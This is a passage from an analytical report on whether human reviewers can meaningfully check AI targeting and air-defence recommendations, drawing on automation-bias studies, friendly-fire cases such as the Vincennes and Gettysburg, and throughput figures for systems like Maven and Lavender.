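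Someone might still prefer the second result if missing a target would do great harm and a mistaken strike would not. In targeting, five more wrong approvals could mean five more attacks on buildings such as clinics, so a commander would need a very strong reason to accept them.

If an experiment reports only how often people accept advice, readers can't tell this outcome from a real improvement. In the Israeli study, the gap between the system and the human officers might have closed because participants approved more of the system's strikes or fewer of the officers'. The report of more thoughtful evaluation is encouraging, but people can think carefully about an explanation and still reach the wrong conclusion.

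Kahn and colleagues note that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or demand a lot of mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, if the system supports its label for the clinic with three reports, an officer might be convinced without realising that all three were copied from the same old database entry. If the explanation gave the date of the latest image instead, the officer would have a reason to doubt the label.

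### What the experiments have not measured

No published experiment seems to have measured how many errors a working military staff catches over long shifts with a real system. The closest studies of senior officers measure their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to find out what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of invented systems to see which ones change people's judgments. A similar experiment, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, varied nine features to see when American service members would be willing to work with AI.

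These surveys can show what officers want from a system, such as human oversight, but not whether they would notice a wrong grid reference when tired. An officer who says they don't trust AI may still approve its output when the queue is long, and one who is enthusiastic about AI may check it carefully.

Staffs also work in teams, while nearly all these experiments tested people one at a time. A colleague might notice what an officer missed, but each may check less carefully because they expect the other to do it. Experiments on individuals can't show which effect is larger.

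A convincing study would follow the same staff for weeks and compare their decisions with answers the researchers already know. It would have to count the hazards and targets the software missed, the bad recommendations staff accepted, and the good ones they rejected. It would also need a similar staff doing the work without the software. Without such a study, a commander whose night shift approves 98 percent of the software's recommendations cannot tell from published figures whether the staff are checking too little or the software is very good.

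## What do air-defence accidents show about checking in seconds?

In the last seconds before firing, an air-defence crew usually has time for one useful check, such as reading an aircraft's altitude from a console instead of relying on a colleague's shout. An officer on the USS Vincennes didn't do this in 1988, and the ship shot down an airliner. Problems such as faulty identification equipment take too long to sort out when a missile may be approaching, so crews have to deal with them beforehand.

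Air defence combines airspace deconfliction and targeting. A crew has to decide whether a dot on a screen is an attacker, a friendly aircraft or a civilian one, often after the software or a colleague has labelled it a threat.

Air-defence crews have very little time to check a target. An anti-ship missile that flies at 280 metres per second and appears on radar 28 kilometres away will arrive in 100 seconds, and the crew must fire well before then. Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit an American warship, the USS Stark, by mistake, and that attack influenced the captain of the USS Vincennes a year later.

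### How identification friend or foe fails

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or battery sends a coded radio signal towards an aircraft, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. These codes belong to different modes. In 1988, some modes were for military aircraft only, but any aircraft could reply in Mode III, which airliners used.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) can't positively identify a foe. If no reply arrives, the aircraft may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder, or the ship's equipment may have missed the reply. Replies can also mislead. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Iranian military aircraft had replied in civilian as well as military modes and sometimes followed airliners' routes. An operator may also receive a reply from an aircraft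 other than the one they selected.

A 1991 US Navy training manual warned crews that their IFF equipment might be faulty and advised them to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that didn't reply. But if time was short, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes this passage. Under that rule, a friendly jet with a broken transponder is in most danger when the crew have the least time to check it.

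### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The airliner climbed normally, stayed inside its air corridor and transmitted a civilian transponder code throughout. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down, killing everyone on board, roughly 290 people.

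The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the flight, so investigators could compare its data with what the crew reported.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did | A check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away with a civilian code | An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" | Compare it with the airline schedule, allowing for delays |
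| 06:50 | Climbing through 6,000 feet, still with only a civilian code | An operator reported a military code linked to Iran's F-14 fighters, and a colleague tagged the aircraft as an F-14 | Question the aircraft again |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain delayed firing because the ship had detected no fighter radar | Ask the crew of the nearby USS Sides |
| 06:53–06:54 | Climbing past 12,000 feet | A sailor repeatedly reported falling altitude, and the captain fired | Read the altitude on the console |

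The crew tried the first two checks. The identification operator looked at the schedule, but the flight was 27 minutes late. After the report of a military code, the sailor who coordinated the air picture questioned the aircraft again and received only a civilian code. He still became convinced it was an F-14.

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator read the codes on a separate unit, which didn't automatically follow the aircraft he had selected. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds the unit stayed set to read codes from near the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there may have replied, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship.

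Other people doubted that the aircraft was hostile. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors judged that it was an airliner, although their ship's tactical officer didn't recall hearing them say so. The captain of the Sides decided that it was not a threat.

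The false reports of falling altitude began only 20 to 30 seconds before the Vincennes's captain decided to fire. The large screens in front of him couldn't show altitude in real time. His air-defence adviser had the altitude on a console but passed on the reports without checking it. The adviser later said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

The inquiry never fully explained the false reports. Navy medical staff suggested that the sailor had unconsciously fitted what he saw to the attack he expected. He may also have mixed up altitude with range, which really was falling.

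Senior officers disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked, and this one was heading for the ship and not answering warnings.

A simple calculation helps to show why both views are reasonable. Each new sign changes the odds that an aircraft is an attacker as follows:

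new odds = old odds × (chance that an attacker shows the sign ÷ chance that an airliner shows it).

Suppose a captain thinks an attacker and an airliner are equally likely. If 95 percent of attackers and 80 percent of busy airline crews ignore a warning, silence raises the chance of an attack only to 54 percent. If 60 percent of attackers but only 2 percent of airliners that have just taken off would be descending, a report of a descent then raises that chance to 97 percent, while a correct report of a climb lowers it to about 33 percent. These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats silence and the change in altitude as independent signs. But the example shows that reading the altitude could make a great difference, and that a captain might still fire after a correct reading if he saw a one-in-three chance of an attack on his ship.

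Sailors could also easily underestimate how many aircraft overhead were civilian if they remembered mainly the ones their ships had challenged. In the month before the accident, US ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times, with 125 of those challenges going to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air-traffic control centre in a single week that July.

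### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

On the Vincennes, people overlooked correct data, but in the Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system itself gave the crews wrong classifications. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US F/A-18, killing three people.

Kahn and colleagues report that the system was in semi-automatic mode in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, so a human confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. The operators could have checked the track's speed, location, IFF reply and electronic emissions themselves, or asked a headquarters whether it had a friendly flight there. Either check takes time, and Army training had taught them to react quickly.

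In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement the default, noting that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed a series of human and machine failures, and found that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. Critics also said that the training relied on rote drills instead of practice in using judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

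A default designed for missiles is risky when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. In a hypothetical campaign, a battery tracks 5,000 friendly flights and 5 enemy missiles. If the software recognises all 5 missiles but mistakes 1 in 1,000 aircraft for a missile, 5 of its 10 missile warnings will be for friendly aircraft. Operators who have practised only with real threats wouldn't expect so many false warnings from software that is 99.9 percent accurate on aircraft.

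### The Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit its target just after both crew members ejected. The other deactivated before impact, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen for the first time hours earlier, then spent several hours defending itself against drones and anti-ship missiles. The Gettysburg's screens showed the two jets as "unknown". The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the crew believed the jets were enemy anti-ship cruise missiles. The pilot of the first jet was also mistaken. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, he thought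 the Gettysburg's missile was meant for a Houthi weapon until it turned towards him.

The equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports repeated IFF failures that the strike group had left essentially unaddressed. Link 16, the network that ships and jets use to exchange data, also had regular outages. While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre without knowing about the IFF malfunction. The new watch therefore had no reason to discount a missing friendly reply.

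Even so, the watch had "multiple data points" that should have indicated friendly aircraft, The Washington Times reports. The watch could also have asked the carrier whether it had jets returning from that direction. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a voice call of "Stop shooting at us" during the incident. Reports of possible friendly fire were spreading through command channels while the crew could still fire missiles.

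Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people at several levels could have prevented it, according to Task & Purpose. Janes reports that the Navy also blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on board. The Navy later spent $55 million correcting problems with Aegis, so the captain's judgement was probably not the only problem.

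### Shoot-downs in the 2026 Iran war

In the first days of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command called it apparent friendly fire during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and said Kuwait had acknowledged it, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* (2026). Fox News' *3 US warplanes shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses, pilots bail out* (2026) reports that Kuwait's army had said its air defences were confronting "hostile aerial targets". These statements don't identify the weapon, its mode or the reason for the mistake, so they can't show whether the air-defence crew relied too much on automation.

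The cause is less certain for an American F-16 that went down near Oman on 4 December 2026. People familiar with the initial review blamed another American fighter, according to *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026). Iran's military also said that an American jet had shot it down by mistake. Central Command said only that it was investigating the cause, and Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026) relays a New York Times report that friendly fire was one possibility under investigation. If a fighter did fire the shot, we can learn little from the case about crews on ships or at missile batteries.

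The Vincennes case is a good reason to wait for an inquiry's findings before relying on early accounts of an accident. Crowe first announced that the Iranian airliner had been diving outside its normal air corridor, but the inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Do training and default modes explain the difference?

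Patriot and Aegis have much the same modes, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services taught their crews to rely on automation to different degrees. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled operators to engage early. The Navy had several sailors work on identifying a track, and it stressed in training that the equipment could fail.

Training and default modes probably explain part of the difference, but the two services also had different missions. Patriot's default was designed for ballistic missiles, which leave almost no time for a decision, whereas the Vincennes tracked the airliner for seven minutes. Researchers also can't tell from a few accidents which approach is safer. They would need to know how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how many real threats each crew missed.

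The Vincennes fits the argument in one respect, because people supplied the wrong identification. Aegis recorded a civilian code and a steady climb, but a person had to infer from these that the aircraft was civilian. Kahn and colleagues overstate what the system could do when they say it correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

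There is also little sign that the crew distrusted Aegis. The air-defence adviser trusted his colleagues and didn't look at the system's data. Once a sailor entered "F-14", that label appeared on the same screens as the radar tracks, which may have made a person's guess look like a measurement.

The Gettysburg shoot-down is a useful test of the CSET argument because it happened a month after the study came out. If Navy training makes crews sceptical of their equipment, they should hesitate to treat a missing friendly reply as a sign of an attack. The Gettysburg's crew may instead have made an error of omission by failing to recognise friendly aircraft that the system had not marked as friendly. But the new watch hadn't heard about the IFF fault, and general scepticism is much less useful than knowing that a particular device is broken.

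The accidents suggest that training and default modes affect which mistakes a crew tends to make, but neither service's approach prevented a shoot-down. Researchers could test this more directly by giving the same crews simulated raids in different modes, with friendly aircraft among the missiles.

### What a crew can check in time

The Vincennes's crew had 7 minutes and 5 seconds between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for roughly the second half of that time, but he was mostly dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. Crowe accepted that a crew in battle can't double-check everything, but he wanted senior officers to confirm important reports, particularly those that change their understanding of the situation just before firing. The report of falling altitude was one of these, and checking it on the console would have taken a couple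 of seconds.

Such a check is useful only if its result could change what the crew do. For example, they might agree beforehand to let an aircraft come two nautical miles closer if it is climbing and replying with a civilian code. At the airliner's speed of 383 knots, that would give them about 19 more seconds, which might be enough to ask another ship what its crew can see.

Safe routes have to be agreed much earlier. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes inquiry, suggested that airliners climb to 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, because ships would probably not see an aircraft at that height as a threat. A reserved return route can similarly help keep friendly jets from being mistaken for threats, as procedural control does for helicopters. Such a route works only if the crew on watch know it, and an enemy missile might still fly along it.

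Fogarty also recommended making the IFF unit follow the selected aircraft automatically and showing altitude on the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays. Fogarty also wanted ships to include an aircraft's own code in their warnings, so that its pilot would know who they were addressing. The warnings could also create danger. In June 1988, a British Airways pilot followed an American warship's instruction to turn and immediately had a near miss with another civilian aircraft.

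Commanders can also choose the mode according to the threat. A Patriot commander might allow automatic fire only at tracks that look too fast and steep to be aircraft, and have a person identify everything else. This would give crews more time to recognise friendly jets. But if the software miscalculated a jet's path and classified the jet as a ballistic missile, the system would fire without a person checking the track first.

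Rules on holding fire matter most when equipment is broken. The Gettysburg's outgoing watch could have told the new one that IFF was unreliable. A standing rule could then have required the crew to call the carrier before firing if their main reason was that the contact gave no friendly reply. If the contact was really a missile flying at 280 metres per second, it would come 2.8 kilometres closer during a ten-second call. The ship can wait that long only if the crew would still have time to stop the missile, and they can work out the minimum distance for that before the watch begins.

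## Can people still check when recommendations come by the thousand?

People can check thousands of recommendations if there are enough reviewers, or if the software offers hundreds of options for one decision and the commander needs only a few. Twenty reviewers with 1,500 new targets to check in a shift have about six minutes for each. In that time they could open a recent image, but probably not also search public maps and websites for a school.

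### What the large numbers count

US forces hit over 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the campaign, an opening attack nearly twice as large as the 2003 one on Iraq, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*. Colonel Pickler's figure of 1,500 targets a day is a forecast of how many the Army would need to "process" in a war in Europe. The news site Dagens quotes him as calling that volume "beyond the human scope". Staff would presumably reject some of those targets as decoys, duplicates or protected buildings.

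The comparison between 20 people using Maven in 2022 and 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003 is about staff numbers. If both staffs handled equally many targets, each person in 2022 dealt with a hundred times as many. Scrutiny per target need not have fallen by the same factor, because the older staff spent much of their time moving data. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that people used to shift detections by hand across "eight or nine systems". The ratio doesn't show how much of the staff reduction came from less copying and how much from less checking. The 2022 figure also comes from a unit that had practice with Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the corps' first test of the system, in August 2020, "did not go especially well".

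### Minutes per target

Twenty reviewers on an eight-hour shift have 160 person-hours, or 9,600 minutes. That allows an average of 6.4 minutes for each of 1,500 targets, if no one takes a break or stops to discuss a difficult case.

| Time spent on each target | Person-hours for 1,500 targets | Reviewers needed for an eight-hour shift |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 8.3 | about 1 |
| 6.4 minutes | 160 | 20 |
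| 10 minutes | 250 | 32 |
| 30 minutes | 750 | 94 |
| 30 minutes from each of two reviewers | 1,500 | 188 |

Three shifts of 20 people would raise the time per target to about 19 minutes. If the commander insists on half an hour, the 20 people on duty can finish 40 targets an hour, while 62 or 63 new ones arrive. After a day, 540 targets are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait more than 13 hours. By then, a missile launcher on the list will probably have driven away, and the evidence about the other targets will be half a day older.

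The staff could ask for more reviewers or drop the less important targets, but someone would have to decide to do either. Tired reviewers can shorten each check without any such decision.

When reviewers skip checks, the harm depends on which checks they skip. Skipping a second reading of the same database entry may do no harm, but if they stop opening recent images, they will miss a change in a building's use. There seem to be no published measurements of how the share of errors military reviewers catch varies with the time they have.

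### Targets prepared before the war

Staff had prepared many of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran long in advance, and they had some days to assess the list once they expected the operation. They therefore did not need to do 1,000 complete reviews that day. Twenty people working eight hours a day for five days could spend 48 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. If they had to do all the reviews on the day of the strikes, they would have less than 10 minutes for each.

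Reviewers may also have to review more targets than are struck. If they reject one proposed target in five, they must review 1,250 for every 1,000 struck.

A quieter day later in a war may be harder for reviewers. As forces work through the fixed sites on the prepared list, more of the remaining targets will be ones found that morning. Spending five minutes on a final check of each of 1,000 prepared targets takes 83 person-hours. Reviewing 300 new targets for half an hour each takes 150 person-hours, and most of that work has to be done before the target moves.

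Early work only saves time on the day if the facts haven't changed since, as they had at Minab.

### Six thousand solutions to twenty problems

The experiment in which Major General Claude found unworkable plans was the second in an Air Force series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), held in Las Vegas in 2025. Seven teams, six of them from industry, had two weeks to write software that chose the best available weapon for a target someone had already identified. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. At two minutes a plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write their three.

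*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) gives 6,000 without the word "each", so that may be the combined total for both systems.

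Nobody has to check all 300, because a commander will carry out only one or two. Collins reports that the systems ranked their recommendations and in most cases gave reasons for the ranking. Suppose 70 percent of the options would work, and a reviewer starts at the top of each list and stops at the first good one. On average the reviewer will examine about 1.4 options per problem, or about 29 for all 20 problems, which is manageable in a morning.

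The calculation assumes that the bad options are scattered at random through the list, but they may well not be. The 70 percent comes from one case in Henley's account, in which a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. So at least two thirds of the invalid ones seem to have had the same cause. If a tool ignores cloud, it may put infrared-guided weapons at the top of every list, and a reviewer who doesn't think of cloud will pass all of them. But a reviewer who notices the problem can get the whole batch fixed at once.

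The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad plan. Claude described the errors as subtle, and Breaking Defense adds that subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones. Claude blamed the errors on the two-week deadline and expected later tools to do better.

The software did much better in the third experiment. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid", against 48 percent for people, who took around 19 minutes. If those figures are right, a staff that replaced the software's plan with its own would usually have been worse off, and plans written by people need checking at least as much.

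There are reasons to discount the 97 percent, however. It is the figure for the best system rather than the average one, and one participant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions". The simulation could not fully include weather, which had led an algorithm into error in the second experiment, so people entered its effects by hand. Henley works in public affairs for the wing that took part, and doesn't say how many plans the judges scored.

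Neither experiment tested whether the target was correctly identified in the record. A plan to strike a clinic can be tactically valid if the aircraft and weapon are suitable and the aircraft has enough fuel to return.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about very short reviews comes from an April 2024 report on Israel's Lavender system by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. The magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said that early in the war he typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

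According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand, found that about 90 percent were right, and then allowed its staff to rely on the list. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were not militants. Checking the target's sex would identify the women among them but none of the men.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to check independently whether each target met the requirements of the law and its own directives.

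The existence of Lavender is no longer much in dispute. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list it among the foreign decision-support systems that journalists and researchers have described in detail. How long officers looked at each name is still disputed. The 20-second figure depends on anonymous testimony that the military contradicts, and no inquiry seems to have published the logs that would settle the question. The experiments in which Israeli soldiers distrusted a replica of a targeting system don't settle it either, since those soldiers weighed simulated strikes without a wartime queue of names waiting.

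If the testimony is accurate, the number of targets may explain less about why checks were so short than it appears to. One officer, whose account The Guardian also published, said he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes. He may have had many other duties, but with three hours for the job he could have given each target three minutes. The checks may have been short more because of what his commanders asked of him and the belief that the machine had already done the work.

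### What happens to the time that software saves

Admiral Cooper of Centcom wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who quote him, argue that decision-support systems can speed up staff work and reduce the labour it needs while preserving its quality and human judgement. They also point out that large staffs with rigorous procedures still made mistakes, such as the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

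Whether collecting information faster leaves more time for judgement depends on how many targets the commander then asks for. In a hypothetical example, 20 people spend an hour on each target, 50 minutes collecting information and 10 minutes judging it. New software cuts the collecting to 2 minutes.

| | Targets per eight-hour shift | Minutes to judge each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the software | 160 | 10 |
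| After, with the same number of targets | 160 | 58 |
| After, with the same time for judgement | 800 | 10 |
| After, with 1,500 targets | 1,500 | 4.4 |

The Air Force's publicity for DASH contains both hopes. A Canadian captain in the third experiment said that AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". After the second experiment, the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said the output gave commanders options to "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", or carry out several attacks at once.

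Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes one way this could happen. A partly false intelligence assessment feeds into a targeting recommendation, someone approves it within seconds, and the faster the connected systems run, the less chance anyone has to notice the error.

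Hehir's sequence is hypothetical, but some evidence supports it. At Centcom, the work that shrank from hours to minutes before the Iran strikes included assessing how a target fitted the operation's objectives. That assessment depends partly on judgement, so the software had taken over more than clerical work. Still, staff may have used those hours badly, and nobody has published how much time they now spend on the rest of a review.

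Slow checking is also risky, because a launcher that gets away may fire at somebody. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the question is how fast a military chooses to move despite the danger, or whether it can safely avoid doing so. He thought the present approach was to move very fast.

Faster detection also forces people to make decisions they would not otherwise have faced. Shabibi describes the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State near Barisha, Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander still had to decide, during the raid, who was likely to be inside, and called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been in the vehicle, driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm, though the US military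 rejected his claim of harm.

### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's November 2026 analysis for Airwars and The Intercept is a rare attempt to look for Maven's effect on civilians in public data. It compares the two years before Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia, in December 2017, with the two years after. Airwars builds its record of American strikes in Somalia from official statements, news reports, social media, photographs and military documents obtained by journalists (The Intercept, 2020). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Shabibi's results.

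| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | roughly 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average toll per strike. That number is uncertain, because one or two very deadly attacks can change the average a lot. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but that difference could quite easily be due to chance.

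Maven was also only one of several changes. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, the harm from each, or both.

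Later years suggest that policy mattered a great deal. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years, a drop of about three quarters. If Maven stayed in use there, the drop happened without the software being withdrawn. The figures don't show whether the harm per strike fell as well. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation of 884 air operations, also using Airwars data, which linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm a commander may accept.

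The death counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering almost 19 years, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that the US confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. American forces had confirmed only 5. The four years in Shabibi's comparison add up to at least 104 deaths, more than the archived page's minimum for the whole period, so the analysis seems to include newer information or less well-supported reports. This wouldn't bias the comparison if reporting was equally good in both of the periods compared, but journalists and local people may have recorded a larger share of deaths once the strikes became frequent.

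Bot Mutiny cites Katrina Manson's finding that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. These figures are inconclusive, because Maven's developers first trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, and the models may have worked best there.

Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and the article included no response from the Pentagon. The figures fit Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that harm has fallen, but they can't establish whether Maven contributed to the rise.

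A better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months. Researchers can't make that comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. After a strike in Iraq in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". Yet Hehir reports that when the Pentagon was asked about AI and civilian deaths in Iraq that year, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

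## How should a check be designed so that it catches errors?

A check catches more errors when it gives reviewers evidence that the software did not use and lets them compare it quickly with the software's answer. It also seems to help if reviewers form their own view before they see that answer. Nearly all the experiments on these measures used civilian tasks, such as solving mazes or choosing food, so they show how people tend to treat a computer's advice but not how many wrong targets a military staff would catch.

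*Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) divides the management of an error into detecting, understanding and correcting it. An airspace officer who sees two programs put a corridor in different places has detected an error, but still has to find out which program is right and needs the authority to hold the shot in the meantime.

### A limit on old data

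The software can guard against old inputs, such as the imagery behind the Minab strike, by showing the age of the data beside every output and blocking the output once that age passes a limit. The display has to show when someone last observed the relevant fact, since a record may carry yesterday's date only because a clerk corrected its spelling.

For an aircraft, staff can work out the limit by rearranging the earlier distance rule. The position must be newer than

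distance from the shell's path ÷ speed − approval delay − flight time of the shell.

A fixed 60-second limit on the age of a helicopter's reported position would block some safe shots and allow some dangerous ones. If the helicopter flies at 62 metres per second, approval takes 30 seconds and the shell is in the air for 60 seconds, then a position 12 kilometres from the shell's path stays usable for about 100 seconds. At 9 kilometres, it stays usable for 55 seconds. Closer than about 5.6 kilometres, even a brand-new position is too old, and the staff need the pilot's agreement to stay clear.

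For a building, the limit depends on how often buildings change use. If 1 percent changed use each year (an invented rate), a six-month limit would keep out-of-date entries to about 5 in 1,000.

Past the limit, the software can either warn the operator or block the action. Aircraft makers have chosen differently. In a study for CSET, Kahn and colleagues explain that Airbus's automation stops pilots from flying outside safe limits, while Boeing's warns them and lets them override it. They conclude that either approach works when the maker applies it consistently in design, training and operation.

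For planned strikes, a block seems better than a warning, since officials at Minab reportedly ignored repeated warnings about old intelligence. A named senior officer could still lift the block and give a reason.

A limit can create a lot of work. If 600 of 1,000 records are past it and each takes ten minutes to refresh, the staff need 100 hours. Staff under that pressure may enter a new date without checking any evidence, so the software should accept a new date only with the new evidence attached. Too many warnings can also hide the important one. Kahn and colleagues report that before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening.

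### A second source that the reviewer has to use

Adding a second source to the screen isn't enough for people to catch errors. In the flight experiment with students, they knew that the computer could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The computer gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. *Automation* reports that the students followed 3.92 of the six on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

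A better check requires the reviewer to use the second source. For example, the software might hold a fire mission until the officer types in the position that the pilot gives by radio, and then compare that position with the tracked one. The software should hide the tracked position until the officer has entered the pilot's, because a busy officer could otherwise copy it.

The second source also must not fail at the same time as the first. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested this with 192 people in simulated civilian air traffic control. One aid highlighted aircraft that were going to conflict or nearly conflict, and left people to resolve the conflicts. Another resolved conflicts by itself. The automation failed once for each participant.

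| Aids provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving aid only | Resolving aid | Baseline |
| Both | Resolving aid only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting aid only | Highlighting aid | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, people also noticed the other aid's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. But when both failed, people did worse than those who never had the highlighting. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. An airspace display that highlights conflicts could have the same effect on an operator if a drone is missing from the display's data.

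Sources that fail independently will sometimes disagree. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended that designers look for situations in which people or systems that work together receive contradictory information. A staff could agree on a rule before the shift, such as holding the shot if the pilot and the display differ by more than a kilometre. Staff lose time under this rule whenever the display is right and the pilot misreads a map.

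### Judging before the software answers

Reviewers who see the software's label first may look at the evidence only to confirm it. To prevent this, the software can hide its label until the reviewer has recorded their own.

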